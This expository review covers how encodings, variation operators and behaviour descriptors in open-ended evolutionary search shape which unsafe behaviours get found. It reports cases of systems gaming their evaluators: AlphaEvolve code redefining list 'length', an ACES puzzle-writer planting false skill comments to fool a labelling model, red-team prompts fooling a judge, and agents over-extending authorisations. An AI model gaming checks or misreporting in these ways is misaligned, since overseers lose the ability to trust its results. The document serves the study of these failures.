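# How representation choices in open-ended search shape which unsafe behaviours are discovered

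## How open-ended search works and where representation enters

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods meant to keep producing new and varied results, with no single final target. Most of these methods descend from evolutionary algorithms, which loosely imitate natural selection by making many variants of something, testing them, keeping some, and making further variants from the survivors. Engineers have used them to collect gaits for robots and, more recently, to find prompts that make chatbots misbehave and to write new programs. Much of the work belongs to a branch called quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. It returns a collection, often of several thousand solutions, rather than the single answer an ordinary optimiser returns.

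Open-ended searches regularly produce behaviour that nobody planned, some of it useful and some harmful. What they produce depends partly on the search's *representation*, which people choose before the search starts. The representation includes how to encode a candidate, how to alter it, and what to measure to tell candidates apart. Few experiments both vary the representation and count unsafe behaviour, so most of the evidence covers only one or the other.

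### The search loop

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) is a convenient example because it describes its search in unusual detail. The search was meant to find a large stock of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if a leg broke, the robot could switch to a gait that still worked. Each round picked a stored gait, altered a copy of it, ran the copy in a physics simulator, scored it, and either stored it or threw it away. The search repeated this 40 million times, which took about two weeks on one computer.

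The search stores each gait as a list of 36 numbers, six for each leg. These six set how far the leg's joints swing, when in the cycle they swing, and what share of the time they spend at each end of the swing. Each number can take any of 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible lists. Such a list is a *genotype*, the form of a candidate that the search stores and alters. The *phenotype* is what the genotype produces when a computer decodes or runs it. Here, the phenotype is the moving robot, including its behaviour.

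The *encoding* is the rule that turns genotypes into phenotypes. For this robot, it is a short formula that converts the 36 numbers into motor commands. Each leg has three motors, and the formula always sends the third motor the opposite of what it sends the second, to keep the lower leg vertical. This is a sensible design choice, but it means the search can never find a gait, good or bad, in which those two motors move independently.

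In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) distinguish a *direct encoding*, in which each part of the genotype sets one part of the phenotype, from a *generative* (or indirect) *encoding*, in which one part of the genotype shapes many parts of the phenotype. The robot's encoding is close to direct, except for the linked motors. A generative version might store a single rhythm and a rule for repeating it across all six legs, so one small change would alter the whole gait.

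The *variation operator* is the procedure that makes new candidates from old ones. Cully and colleagues used a plain mutation in which each of the 36 numbers has a 5% chance of changing to a random value, so a child differs from its parent in fewer than two numbers on average. Other operators combine two parents (crossover) or, where the genotype is text, have a language model rewrite it. *Locality* is the degree to which a small change in the genotype makes a small change in the phenotype. A slightly wider swing in one joint usually leaves a gait recognisable, whereas deleting one character from a program can stop it running.

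After each run, the search takes two measurements. The *evaluator* is the code, simulator or judge model that scores a candidate. For the robot, it is the simulator plus a rule that measures how far the body moves forward in five seconds. The *behaviour descriptor* is a measured feature that the search uses to tell candidates apart and file them. Cully and colleagues used six, one for the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The score describes how well a candidate solves the problem, and the descriptor describes how it does so (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020, *Quality-Diversity Optimization*). The *archive* is the collection of candidates that the search has stored.

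### MAP-Elites, with one round worked through

The robot's gaits came from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate found in each cell of a grid of behaviours. Mouret and Clune's basic version runs as follows.

1. Choose a score and one or more descriptors, and cut each descriptor into ranges. The ranges form the grid. With five levels for each of six feet, the robot's grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.
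2. Make some random genotypes (400 for the robot), run them, and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, each with the same chance, and copy the genotype in it.
4. Apply the variation operator to the copy.
5. Run the result and record its score and its descriptor.
6. Look up the matching cell. If it is empty, store the newcomer. If it is occupied, keep whichever of the two has the higher score and discard the other.
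7. Go back to step 3 until the time or computing budget runs out.

A grid of four cells is enough to show the effect. In this example, the descriptor records only whether the front feet spend most of their time on the ground and whether the rear feet do. The scores below are invented distances in metres, and the round produces three children.

| Feet on the ground | Before | Newcomer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
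| Front rarely, rear rarely | empty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Front rarely, rear mostly | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Front mostly, rear rarely | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| Front mostly, rear mostly | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The child that covers 1.1 metres came from the 1.2-metre parent in the bottom row. Its mutation lifted the front feet, so it goes in a different cell from its parent and replaces the gait there, which covered 0.9 metres. Another child covers 1.0 metres and lands in the bottom row, where it is discarded because the existing gait covers 1.2. The last child covers only 0.3 metres, but it stays because nothing else in the archive moves that way.

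A worse gait has survived while a better one was discarded, because candidates compete only with others in the same cell. The odd 0.3-metre gait can now become a parent, and its descendants may reach behaviours that no descendant of the good walkers would. This is much of the method's appeal, and also why it often produces surprises. Nobody can choose which cell a child will land in, because its descriptor is unknown until it has run.

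*Coverage* is the share of archive cells that hold a candidate. In the example, it rises from 75% to 100%. The robot search ended with roughly 13,000 gaits, a coverage of about 83%. The *QD-score* is the sum of the best scores in all cells, with empty cells counting as zero. In the example, it rises from 2.7 to 3.2. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh and colleagues (2016) used the QD-score to compare algorithms.

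Neither coverage nor QD-score is enough by itself. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites 20 times on simulated robots that drive through a maze, with a grid of 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Three of the runs filled the whole grid, yet their QD-scores were only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many cells held robots that mostly drove around inside a dead end. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that archives with equal QD-scores can differ in coverage and in their best candidate. For example, two gaits of 1.6 metres and two empty cells would also add up to 3.2. Both measures also assume that the evaluator and the descriptor are accurate, so an archive full of candidates that exploit their flaws will score highly.

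### The same parts in prompts and programs

Red-teaming means probing a system for weaknesses, for instance by looking for prompts that make a chatbot give harmful replies. Automated red-teaming searches and searches that evolve programs have the same parts as the robot search.

| Part | Walking robot | Red-teaming prompt | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype | 36 numbers | the prompt's text | source code |
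| Encoding | formula for motor commands | any fixed template, then the chatbot under test | the fixed code around the program, then the interpreter |
| Phenotype | the robot's gait | the reply that the prompt draws | what the program does when it runs |
| Variation operator | random changes to a few numbers | a rewrite by a language model | an edit by a language model |
| Behaviour descriptor | time each foot spends on the ground | for example, type of harm and style of wording | for example, length and use of memory |
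| Evaluator | simulated distance in five seconds | a judge model that rates the reply | tests or a scoring script |

Researchers have to choose the features that MAP-Elites uses to sort solutions. *DEI* (2026), for example, applies MAP-Elites to small programs that fight each other inside a shared memory. It sorts them by code length multiplied by average lifespan, and by the fraction of the memory that each one touches. Sorting the same programs by the instructions they use could have produced a different collection.

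When searching over prompts or programs, the designer must also choose the *editable surface*, which is the set of files, fields or parameters the search is allowed to change. A red-teaming search might rewrite a whole conversation or only one sentence in a template. A program search might change a single function or a whole directory that includes the test script.

### Reward hacking, and two reasons to run a search

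*Reward hacking* means scoring well on an evaluator without achieving what the evaluator was meant to measure. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace it to two overlapping causes. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing, and sometimes the score is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets a candidate bypass the task.

The robot search would have ranked some falls above any walk if it had trusted the raw distance readings. On the physical machine, software used a camera on the robot's back to estimate the distance travelled. When a damaged robot flipped over, the software could report a jump of several metres forward or backward, while the fast gaits covered about 1.6 metres in the five seconds allowed. Cully and colleagues therefore set every reading below zero or above two metres to zero. Programs can earn undeserved scores in more elaborate ways.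 In *AlphaEvolve*, a Google system, a language model rewrites code and an evaluator scores the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports one user's account of an AlphaEvolve program that had defined a new type of list in which "length" meant something else.

*Unsafe behaviour* is a broader term that covers reward hacking, harmful output, and any other harmful or unintended strategy. Its exact boundary depends on the study.

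Whether such a find is useful depends on the purpose of the search. The page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, lists finding adversarial prompts for Meta's Llama 3 model and discovering new mathematics with AlphaEvolve as two prominent recent uses of MAP-Elites. The Llama search was meant to find failures, so a prompt that makes the model fail is a success. The same applies to generators of test scenarios, such as the one in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020). AlphaEvolve is meant to find solutions, and an exploit there takes the place of the answer somebody wanted.

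Unsafe behaviour can arise without an attacker. In the controlled experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), self-modifying agents carried authorisations over to cases where they no longer held, even without poisoned memory or malicious instructions. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search over the software scaffolding around a coding agent reached 100 for both working and secure code on 30 tasks where the original scaffolding scored 46.7, but inspection of the runs showed that the code was not secure. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked coding agents through successive search steps and found that further search did not reliably remove reward hacking, and that the most severe cases often got worse.

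A search for failures can suffer from reward hacking as well. Its evaluator is often another model, and in an early version of Rainbow Teaming, a red-teaming system, the search filled its archive with prompts that fooled the evaluator. An archive of "failures" may therefore mix real weaknesses in the target with mistakes by the evaluator.

These purposes call for different representations. Someone looking for failures has reason to allow almost anything, including free text, odd characters and long conversations, because real attackers can use all of these and the search cannot find a weakness that the encoding cannot express. Someone looking for solutions has reason to allow less. Alex Novikov worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looks for mathematical constructions by evolving programs. He told Dharna and colleagues that having a language model write code for execution is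 probably more prone to reward hacking than evolving more restricted kinds of object. This is an engineer's impression from long experience and is not backed by a count, but the mechanism is clear. A program can tamper with the memory of the machine that scores it, as one FunSearch program did, while a list of numbers cannot.

Restriction does not always reduce performance. The FunSearch team noticed a symmetry in some of its best programs, limited the search to symmetric constructions, and quickly found much larger ones. Dharna and colleagues also report a case from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The controller kept fusion plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under dangerous strain. The team retrained it without access to those coils, and the new controller did the job without the strain. This fix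 relied on having seen the exploit, since a designer who has not seen it has to guess which options to remove.

### Three choices, and what to ask of them

A designer chooses the encoding, the variation operator and the behaviour descriptor. Each choice can affect which unsafe behaviours the search can reach, which it is likely to find, and which anyone would notice.

Mouret and Clune write that a cell in an archive may stay empty because no genotype produces the corresponding behaviour or because the search fails to find one that does. An empty cell looks the same in both cases, but the difference matters for safety. An unsafe behaviour that the encoding rules out will stay absent for as long as the encoding stays the same, whereas one that the search did not reach may appear in a longer run or with a different operator.

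Encodings strongly affect what a search reaches within a fixed budget. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) compared searches over the weights of a neural network (more than 16,000 numbers) with searches over a 50-number code that a pretrained model turns into behaviour, giving each run 200,000 evaluations. On simple walking tasks, the short code had a modest advantage. On tasks where reward was rare, every search over network weights ended near zero, while the short code still gave broad coverage. Neither pretraining nor a small search space explains this by itself, because one failed method started from weights trained on the same data and another searched a compact code that it learned during the run. Bendib and colleagues counted only useful behaviours, but an encoding that makes those easier to find might do the same for unsafe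 ones, particularly if the pretraining data contained unsafe behaviour.

Variation operators mostly affect how likely the search is to find a given behaviour. Random edits to characters would almost never produce a working list type with a new meaning of "length", but a language model can write one in a single step. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* attributes the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's hacks to this use of a language model to alter code. The researchers gave a second model a list of known hacks and had it check each experiment's design before the search began. This caught common problems, but new hacks still often appeared during the search.

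Descriptors affect where the search goes next, because the next parents come from whatever the archive has kept. In the hardest maze that Pugh and colleagues tried, searches that sorted robots only by the direction they faced did worse than a plain search for the goal, and only one version of them solved any part of the maze, in two of 20 runs. Searches that sorted robots by where they ended up clearly beat the plain search. The choice of descriptor mattered much less for the six-legged robot. Cully and colleagues got similar recovery from damage with several descriptors, even with six picked at random from 63. How much the choice matters evidently varies with the task, and neither study looked at unsafe behaviour.

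Descriptors have their most distinctive effect on what researchers notice. For example, a robot might flip over and be wrongly recorded as having travelled several metres. If the descriptor is foot contact, the robot lands in a cell for gaits in which the feet hardly touch the ground. A huge distance looks suspicious there, and the robots that actually walk keep their own cells. If the descriptor is energy use instead, the fall may land in the same cell as an ordinary walk and replace it.

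A descriptor can also be inaccurate. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle needed, so that the search could place it in the archive. In a trial that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began to put comments at the top of its code that listed skills the code did not use. The labelling model copied these skills into its labels, and most of the archive filled up with simple, unrelated scripts under impressive labels. The comments were part of the genotype and visible to the labelling model, although they had no effect on what the programs did. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labelling model only the code without comments.

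## Theory: what a representation makes possible, likely and easy to reach

A representation affects which unsafe behaviours a search finds in three ways. The encoding determines which behaviours are possible. The number of genotypes that produce a behaviour affects how likely the search is to find it. The encoding and the variation operator together determine which behaviours are easy to reach from those already found. Most of the relevant theory comes from molecular biology and older work on evolutionary algorithms. Only the results on possibility, which come from reinforcement learning, deal directly with reward hacking.

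### Possibility

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They consider an agent that follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each policy has an expected total reward, written J. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the evaluator computes. The two are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

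J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

This means the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

In this invented example, moving from B to C raises the proxy from 2 to 3 while the true reward falls from 2 to 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the encoding cannot express C, only A and B remain, both rewards prefer B, and the pair is no longer hackable. The proxy is still as flawed, because it would give C three points, but the search cannot produce C.

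Skalse and colleagues prove that reward hacking is hard to rule out on large sets of policies. On the set of all policies whose choices depend only on the current state, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them values all policies equally. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those counts, so each reward has one fixed direction of increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. The same argument applies to any set that leaves room for small changes in every direction, including the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

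By contrast, for almost any finite set of policies and any true reward, some proxy is unhackable and informative without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. The policies' counts must not all lie on one line, because a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat along a line.

Genotypes stored on a computer come from finite sets, so the theorem applies to them. It shows only that some safe proxy exists, and the designer's proxy may not be safe. The six-legged robot also had a finite list of possible gaits, and its raw distance readings would still have rewarded falls. Restricting the policies makes a given proxy safe only if no pair that the proxy misranks is left.

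Removing policy C loses nothing of value, but other restrictions can rule out behaviour we want. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward is one point per clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the rewards are hackable. An encoding that let the robot clean at most one room would leave no misranked pairs, but it would also prevent the robot from cleaning the whole house, as its owner wanted.

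Under this strict definition, one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the search is to meet it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive because a proxy then counts as unhackable only if it equals the true reward apart from a change of scale. Skalse and colleagues concede that it also counts harmless pairs, in which a policy with a low proxy reward has a high true one. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. A search with a hackable proxy could go wrong, but hackability is little guide to whether it will. Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on which policies are compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one pair of rewards unhackable by comparing only two policies, a reference policy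 and the best one according to the current proxy.

A search can go wrong even with the right reward if its simulator is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this in the same way, as a pair of policies that the simulator and reality rank in opposite orders. On large policy sets such pairs are again unavoidable, and here a finite set brings no matching guarantee. The paper does prove a limit that holds for every policy set, and so for every encoding, provided one tolerates small misrankings. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. A misranking counts only if the simulator and reality each separate the two policies by more than ε. None occurs as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter, is at most

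H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the error is 1% and the tolerance is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.1% extends H only to about 33 steps. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, which excludes most simulated robots, but it shows how quickly small errors add up over a long run.

### Likelihood

An encoding that can express an exploit may still rarely produce it. Many genotypes usually produce the same phenotype, and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. Suppose a genotype consists of ten bits, which gives 1,024 genotypes, and only one of them produces the exploit. A search that draws 100 genotypes at random finds it with probability 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰, or about 9%. If a different encoding has 64 genotypes that produce the exploit, the probability is 1 − (960/1024)¹⁰⁰, or more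 than 99%. A tester who makes 100 draws would probably judge the first encoding safe and the second unsafe, although both can express the exploit.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, measured this effect in simulated RNA, where the genotype is a sequence of four kinds of letter and the phenotype is the shape into which the molecule folds. About 1.1 × 10¹² sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes. The researchers let populations drift among the sequences for one common shape and recorded when mutations first produced each of the others. In the simplest case, the median waiting time in generations is

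T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ),

where N is the population size, L the length of the sequence, μ the mutation rate per letter and φ the probability that a mutation produces the shape in question. Halving φ doubles the wait. The RNA runs were slower than the formula predicts, because similar sequences have similar neighbours, but one correction factor was enough to fit them. The most frequent shapes turned up within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had still not appeared.

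Which phenotypes get the large shares? Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a ceiling on the probability P(x) that a random genotype produces phenotype x:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

K(x) approximates the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the encoding. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the ceiling by a factor of 1,024. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, give the example of a monkey at a keyboard, which is far more likely to type a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times than to type those 1,000 characters directly.

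The ceiling applies when there are many phenotypes and far more genotypes, and when the encoding is nonlinear and simple compared with what it produces. Generative encodings often meet these conditions. Dingle and colleagues tested L-systems, in which short rewriting rules grow plant-like shapes, and found that half of all the rule sets produced the same 3% of shapes. An encoding built from a large random matrix, which does not count as simple, was also heavily biased, but not towards simple outputs.

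Many crude exploits, such as standing still, repeating one output or returning a constant, have short descriptions. An encoding biased towards simplicity may therefore produce them early, though nobody in this line of work has counted exploits. The formula gives only an upper limit on how common an exploit can be, so a simple exploit can still be rare, but an intricate one cannot be common where the formula applies. Uneven shares also occur where the same genotype can give different results, as when a chatbot varies its answers to the same prompt. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* found uneven shares in three biological examples of this kind.

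Real searches keep what scores well instead of only drawing at random, but selection cannot favour a phenotype that has not yet appeared. Martin and colleagues simulated this with biomorphs, branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins drew from nine whole-number genes. The starting figure could mutate into a fairly fit figure or, about 50 times less often, into a fitter one. In most runs the common figure took over the population before the rare one appeared, and making the rare one fitter did not make it appear sooner. Schaper and Louis had seen the same effect in RNA and named it the "arrival of the frequent". The effect seems to be strong in nature as well. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that random sampling of sequences, which ignores selection, closely predicts how often RNA shapes occur in living things.

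Selection finds rare exploits much faster when the intermediate steps also score well. In the ten-bit example, suppose the exploit needs all ten bits to be 1 and the evaluator gives a point for each 1. A search that flips one random bit at a time and keeps improvements gets there in about 29 tries on average, even starting from all zeros, while random drawing takes 1,024. Selection doesn't help if the evaluator gives no credit until all ten bits are right, as with a bug that only one exact input can trigger. A rare exploit is therefore much more of a worry when the evaluator rewards partial versions of it, as a judge model might if it raised a reply's score slightly for each confident phrase.

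In MAP-Elites, a common behaviour cannot push rare ones out of their cells in the archive, so it cannot take over as it does in a single population. Rare behaviours still take a long time to find. But if the descriptor counted the 1s in the ten-bit genotype, the archive would keep an example of every intermediate step, whether or not it scored well. The search could then cross a stretch where the score gave no guidance, which would help people looking for failures.

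### Reach

Most new candidates are altered copies of old ones, so what a search finds next depends on what it already has. Suppose four bits encode a motor speed from 0 to 15, and the variation operator flips one bit. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 15 is 1111, so going from 7 to 8 takes four mutations, while going from 7 to 15 takes only one. If a speed of 15 triggers a bug in the simulator, a search at 7 can reach it in a single mutation. An operator that changed the speed by one at a time would need eight steps, and might never get there if the speeds in between scored worse. Gray code, a common remedy, assigns the bit strings so that neighbouring speeds always differ by one bit, but one flip can still take the speed from 0 to 15.

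This is a problem of locality, the degree to which neighbouring genotypes produce neighbouring phenotypes. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026), which compares encodings for a planning problem, summarises Rothlauf's result that high locality in evolutionary search leaves a problem's difficulty unchanged, while low locality changes it. The paper also notes that results for searches that recombine parents conflict with results for searches that only mutate. It describes the matter as unresolved, but high locality as the more reliable choice on average.

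In the extreme case of low locality, an encoding would scatter phenotypes over the genotypes at random. One mutation could then lead almost anywhere, including to exploits unlike anything in the archive. But a child would resemble its parent no more than a random draw would, so the search could not refine what it found. It would find some crude exploits but hardly any polished ones, and the same would be true of legitimate solutions. With high locality, a search that starts far from an exploit tends to stay far from it for a long time, but once it finds a weak version, it can improve that version step by step. Experiments on evolved robots have measured locality by recording how much behaviour changes after a mutation.

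Biomorphs have high locality, because each gene changes by only one step at a time. From one figure that Martin and colleagues examined, a single mutation could reach 261 others out of roughly ten million. In a study that links reach to likelihood, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a ceiling on the probability that a mutation turns phenotype x into phenotype y:

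P(x → y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b).

K(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y once x is known. It is small only if y is simple or resembles x, so only then can a mutation of x be likely to produce y. The expected pattern appeared in four of five biological models and was doubtful in the fifth, a model of proteins, though the exact predictions were often inaccurate. If the same holds for robots and programs, we should expect the exploits near a good solution to be either simple or slight modifications of it.

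Redundancy, in which several genotypes encode the same phenotype, gives the search further routes. A silent mutation, which leaves the phenotype unchanged, still moves the search to a genotype with different neighbours. *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes* (2018) notes that redundant encodings often create neighbouring genotypes with equal scores. Some researchers recommend "synonymous" encodings, in which all the genotypes for one phenotype lie close together. For biomorphs, Martin and colleagues traced a route of 13 mutations from a dot to a beetle. Allowing silent mutations reduced the number of different figures along the way, and so the number of times the score had to rise. In *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022), which studied small evolved programs, improvements mostly started from highly redundant phenotypes. A program could therefore accumulate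 code that has no effect on any test until one more edit activates it, and someone monitoring only its behaviour would see no warning.

Locality depends on both the encoding and the operator. A program has quite different neighbours when a language model rewrites a whole function than when an operator changes single characters, even though the encoding is the same. A stronger model can therefore make new exploits easy to reach without changing which programs the encoding can express.

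### The argument over restriction

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity in deciding how tightly to restrict an open-ended search. It starts from the premise that designers set the conditions from which the search's products emerge, much like the regulator of an economy, rather than specifying the products themselves. The most valuable results are hard to foresee, so a restriction may remove them by accident. Small changes in the conditions can also have large and unpredictable effects later.

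Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies, one where scientists study and share whatever they like and one where a central agency decides what they work on. The controlled society would probably make little progress, while the free one might discover weapons. Evidence from biology is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and call for experiments, including on how the encoding affects what a search discovers.

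Later position papers accept this tension and put more weight on control. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that designers cannot list a system's possible errors in advance, that constraints go out of date as the system and its surroundings change, and that parts that are safe separately may interact badly. They want oversight, constraints and safety tests that keep adapting, and argue that a system cannot have speed, novelty and safety all at once. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on open-ended agents, adds that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to be enough alone and that the safety work must come before large-scale deployment.

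Controlling a search reduces its creativity in some cases but not in others. The cleaning robot lost its best policy along with the misranked pairs, but FunSearch found larger constructions after its designers limited it to symmetric ones. The effect depends on whether the encoding lets a designer remove the bad behaviours without removing the good ones. Sheth and colleagues support their three-way trade-off with examples, such as the slow checks that drug discovery requires, but do not derive it. Banning policy C makes a search safer without slowing it down, and the only novelty lost is an unwanted behaviour.

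The claim that constraints go out of date holds for some constraints more than others. If an encoding rules out a behaviour, it will keep doing so unless the search can rewrite the encoding. However, a change in the environment can make a previously harmless behaviour that the encoding allows harmful. Conclusions that a behaviour is unlikely or hard to reach are much less durable. For example, if just under 3% of genotypes produce an exploit, 100 random draws will miss it about one time in 20. This is a good reason to continue oversight even when the task has not changed.

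The unpredictability of open-ended systems supports the same conclusion. Sheth and colleagues define a system as open-ended if an observer who stops learning finds some later products increasingly hard to predict, and an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts later products better. An evaluator that its designers never update is in the same position as the observer who stops learning.

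Restricting an encoding can also make an exploit more likely to be found. Suppose a designer cuts the 1,024 genotypes to 64, and the single genotype that produces the exploit is among those left. The chance of finding it in 100 random draws rises from 9% to 79%. An encoding that dropped policy B but kept A and C would remove the best honest policy and leave the exploit as the only way to improve on A. A narrow encoding can also easily leave an exploit in place, as the six-legged robot's encoding still allowed the falls that were misread. Cully and colleagues dealt with those falls in the evaluator. That is often the better place for a fix, because it is hard to write an encoding that allows walking but rules out falling.

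Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether a MAP-Elites search can find good candidates for a list of wanted cells without ever finding a high-scoring candidate for any cell on a list of unwanted ones. The search could control this only through its choice of parents. High locality should make this feasible, because children of parents far from the unwanted cells would mostly land far from them too. With low locality, the choice of parents would give little control over where children land. The test also assumes that someone can list the unwanted cells. An exploit that nobody has anticipated will not be on that list, and may well land in a wanted cell.

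## Case reports of evolved exploits

Researchers who run evolutionary searches have long shared stories of unforeseen exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 stories of evolved surprises from the people involved. In some, the *fitness function*, the scoring rule of an evolutionary search, rewarded the wrong thing. In others, the search exploited a simulator bug. Many of the rest describe legitimate solutions that surprised their designers. Several of the exploit stories give enough detail to identify which feature of the representation the exploit needed and to judge whether a different representation would have prevented it.

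### The tic-tac-toe player

In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network that took the board state as input and output its next move. It learned to win many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

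The way the network expressed moves made the exploit much easier to reach. Its output units used an exponential function, which let them cover a wide range of coordinates. For example, if a unit's input rises from 5 to 20, its output rises from about 150 to about 485 million. A linear unit could output the same coordinate, but only with weights millions of times as large, and small mutations would take a very long time to produce them.

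An earlier player from the same department could not have made such a move. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995), in *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, gave their networks 64 output units, one for each square of the Othello board, and played the legal move with the highest output. Even with this bounded output, after 2,000 generations against a search program, the best networks won 70% of their games with an advanced strategy of limiting the opponent's choice of moves. Othello players widely believe that people discovered this strategy only once, in Japan.

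Five-in-a-row has no fixed board, but a designer could limit moves to squares within four of an existing piece. This would remove the exploit and rule out only those legitimate moves that start a new line far from the other pieces, which are probably seldom useful. A looser limit might fail, because a board of 10,000 by 10,000 squares needs 100 megabytes at one byte per square, more than most personal computers had in 1997. The opponents could also have protected themselves by storing only the occupied squares.

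Limits would have worked for some of the other exploits in the collection but not for all of them.

| Task | What evolved | What the exploit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake a landing aircraft gently | a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero | very strong braking commands |
| Design a system of lenses | an excellent design with one lens over 20 metres thick | no limit on thickness |
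| Find low-energy carbon structures | all the atoms at a single point | atoms free to overlap |
| Score highly in the Atari game Q*bert | a sequence of moves that set off a bug worth nearly a million points | ordinary moves |
| Steer game characters around walls | a wiggle that carried them up and over the walls | ordinary movement |

A limit on thickness would have ruled out the giant lens without excluding practical designs. For the carbon structures, the physicists changed their model to stop atoms from overlapping, but the next search returned structures that broke a different law of physics. In Q*bert and the wall-climbing game, the exploits used the same controls as normal play, so almost any encoding that could represent normal play could also have represented the exploits.

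### Twitching swimmers and shrinking robots

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks. The genotype was a graph in which each node described a block, its joint and the neural circuit that drove it. One node could produce a row of similar limbs, which makes this a generative encoding. When Sims selected creatures for swimming speed, some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

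The extra energy came from errors in the simulator. It used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each time step. If a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²,

where f is the number of swings per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, while one that swings ten times a second gains about 39%. Water resistance might absorb the smaller gain, but the larger one could drive the whole creature forward.

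The encoding contributed to the exploit by allowing very small blocks. In the published version of Sims's system, a joint's maximum strength depended on the larger of the two blocks it connected. A tiny block attached to a large body therefore had little mass but was driven by a strong muscle.

A larger minimum size would have made twitching slower and less rewarding. It probably would not have removed the exploit, because the error depends on how fast a part moves, and a large block with a strong joint can also shake. It could also have ruled out small fins for some swimmers that didn't use the exploit. In a related system built by Peter Krcah, mutations could shrink a body part but never delete it. One swimmer had a useless fin that had shrunk to the smallest allowed size and moved to where it interfered least. A higher minimum would have left that creature with a larger useless fin.

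Sims fixed the simulator. The published version uses a more accurate method that shortens the time step when errors grow. This takes more computation but doesn't restrict which bodies can evolve. Creatures in this version swam with paddles, flippers and snake-like movements.

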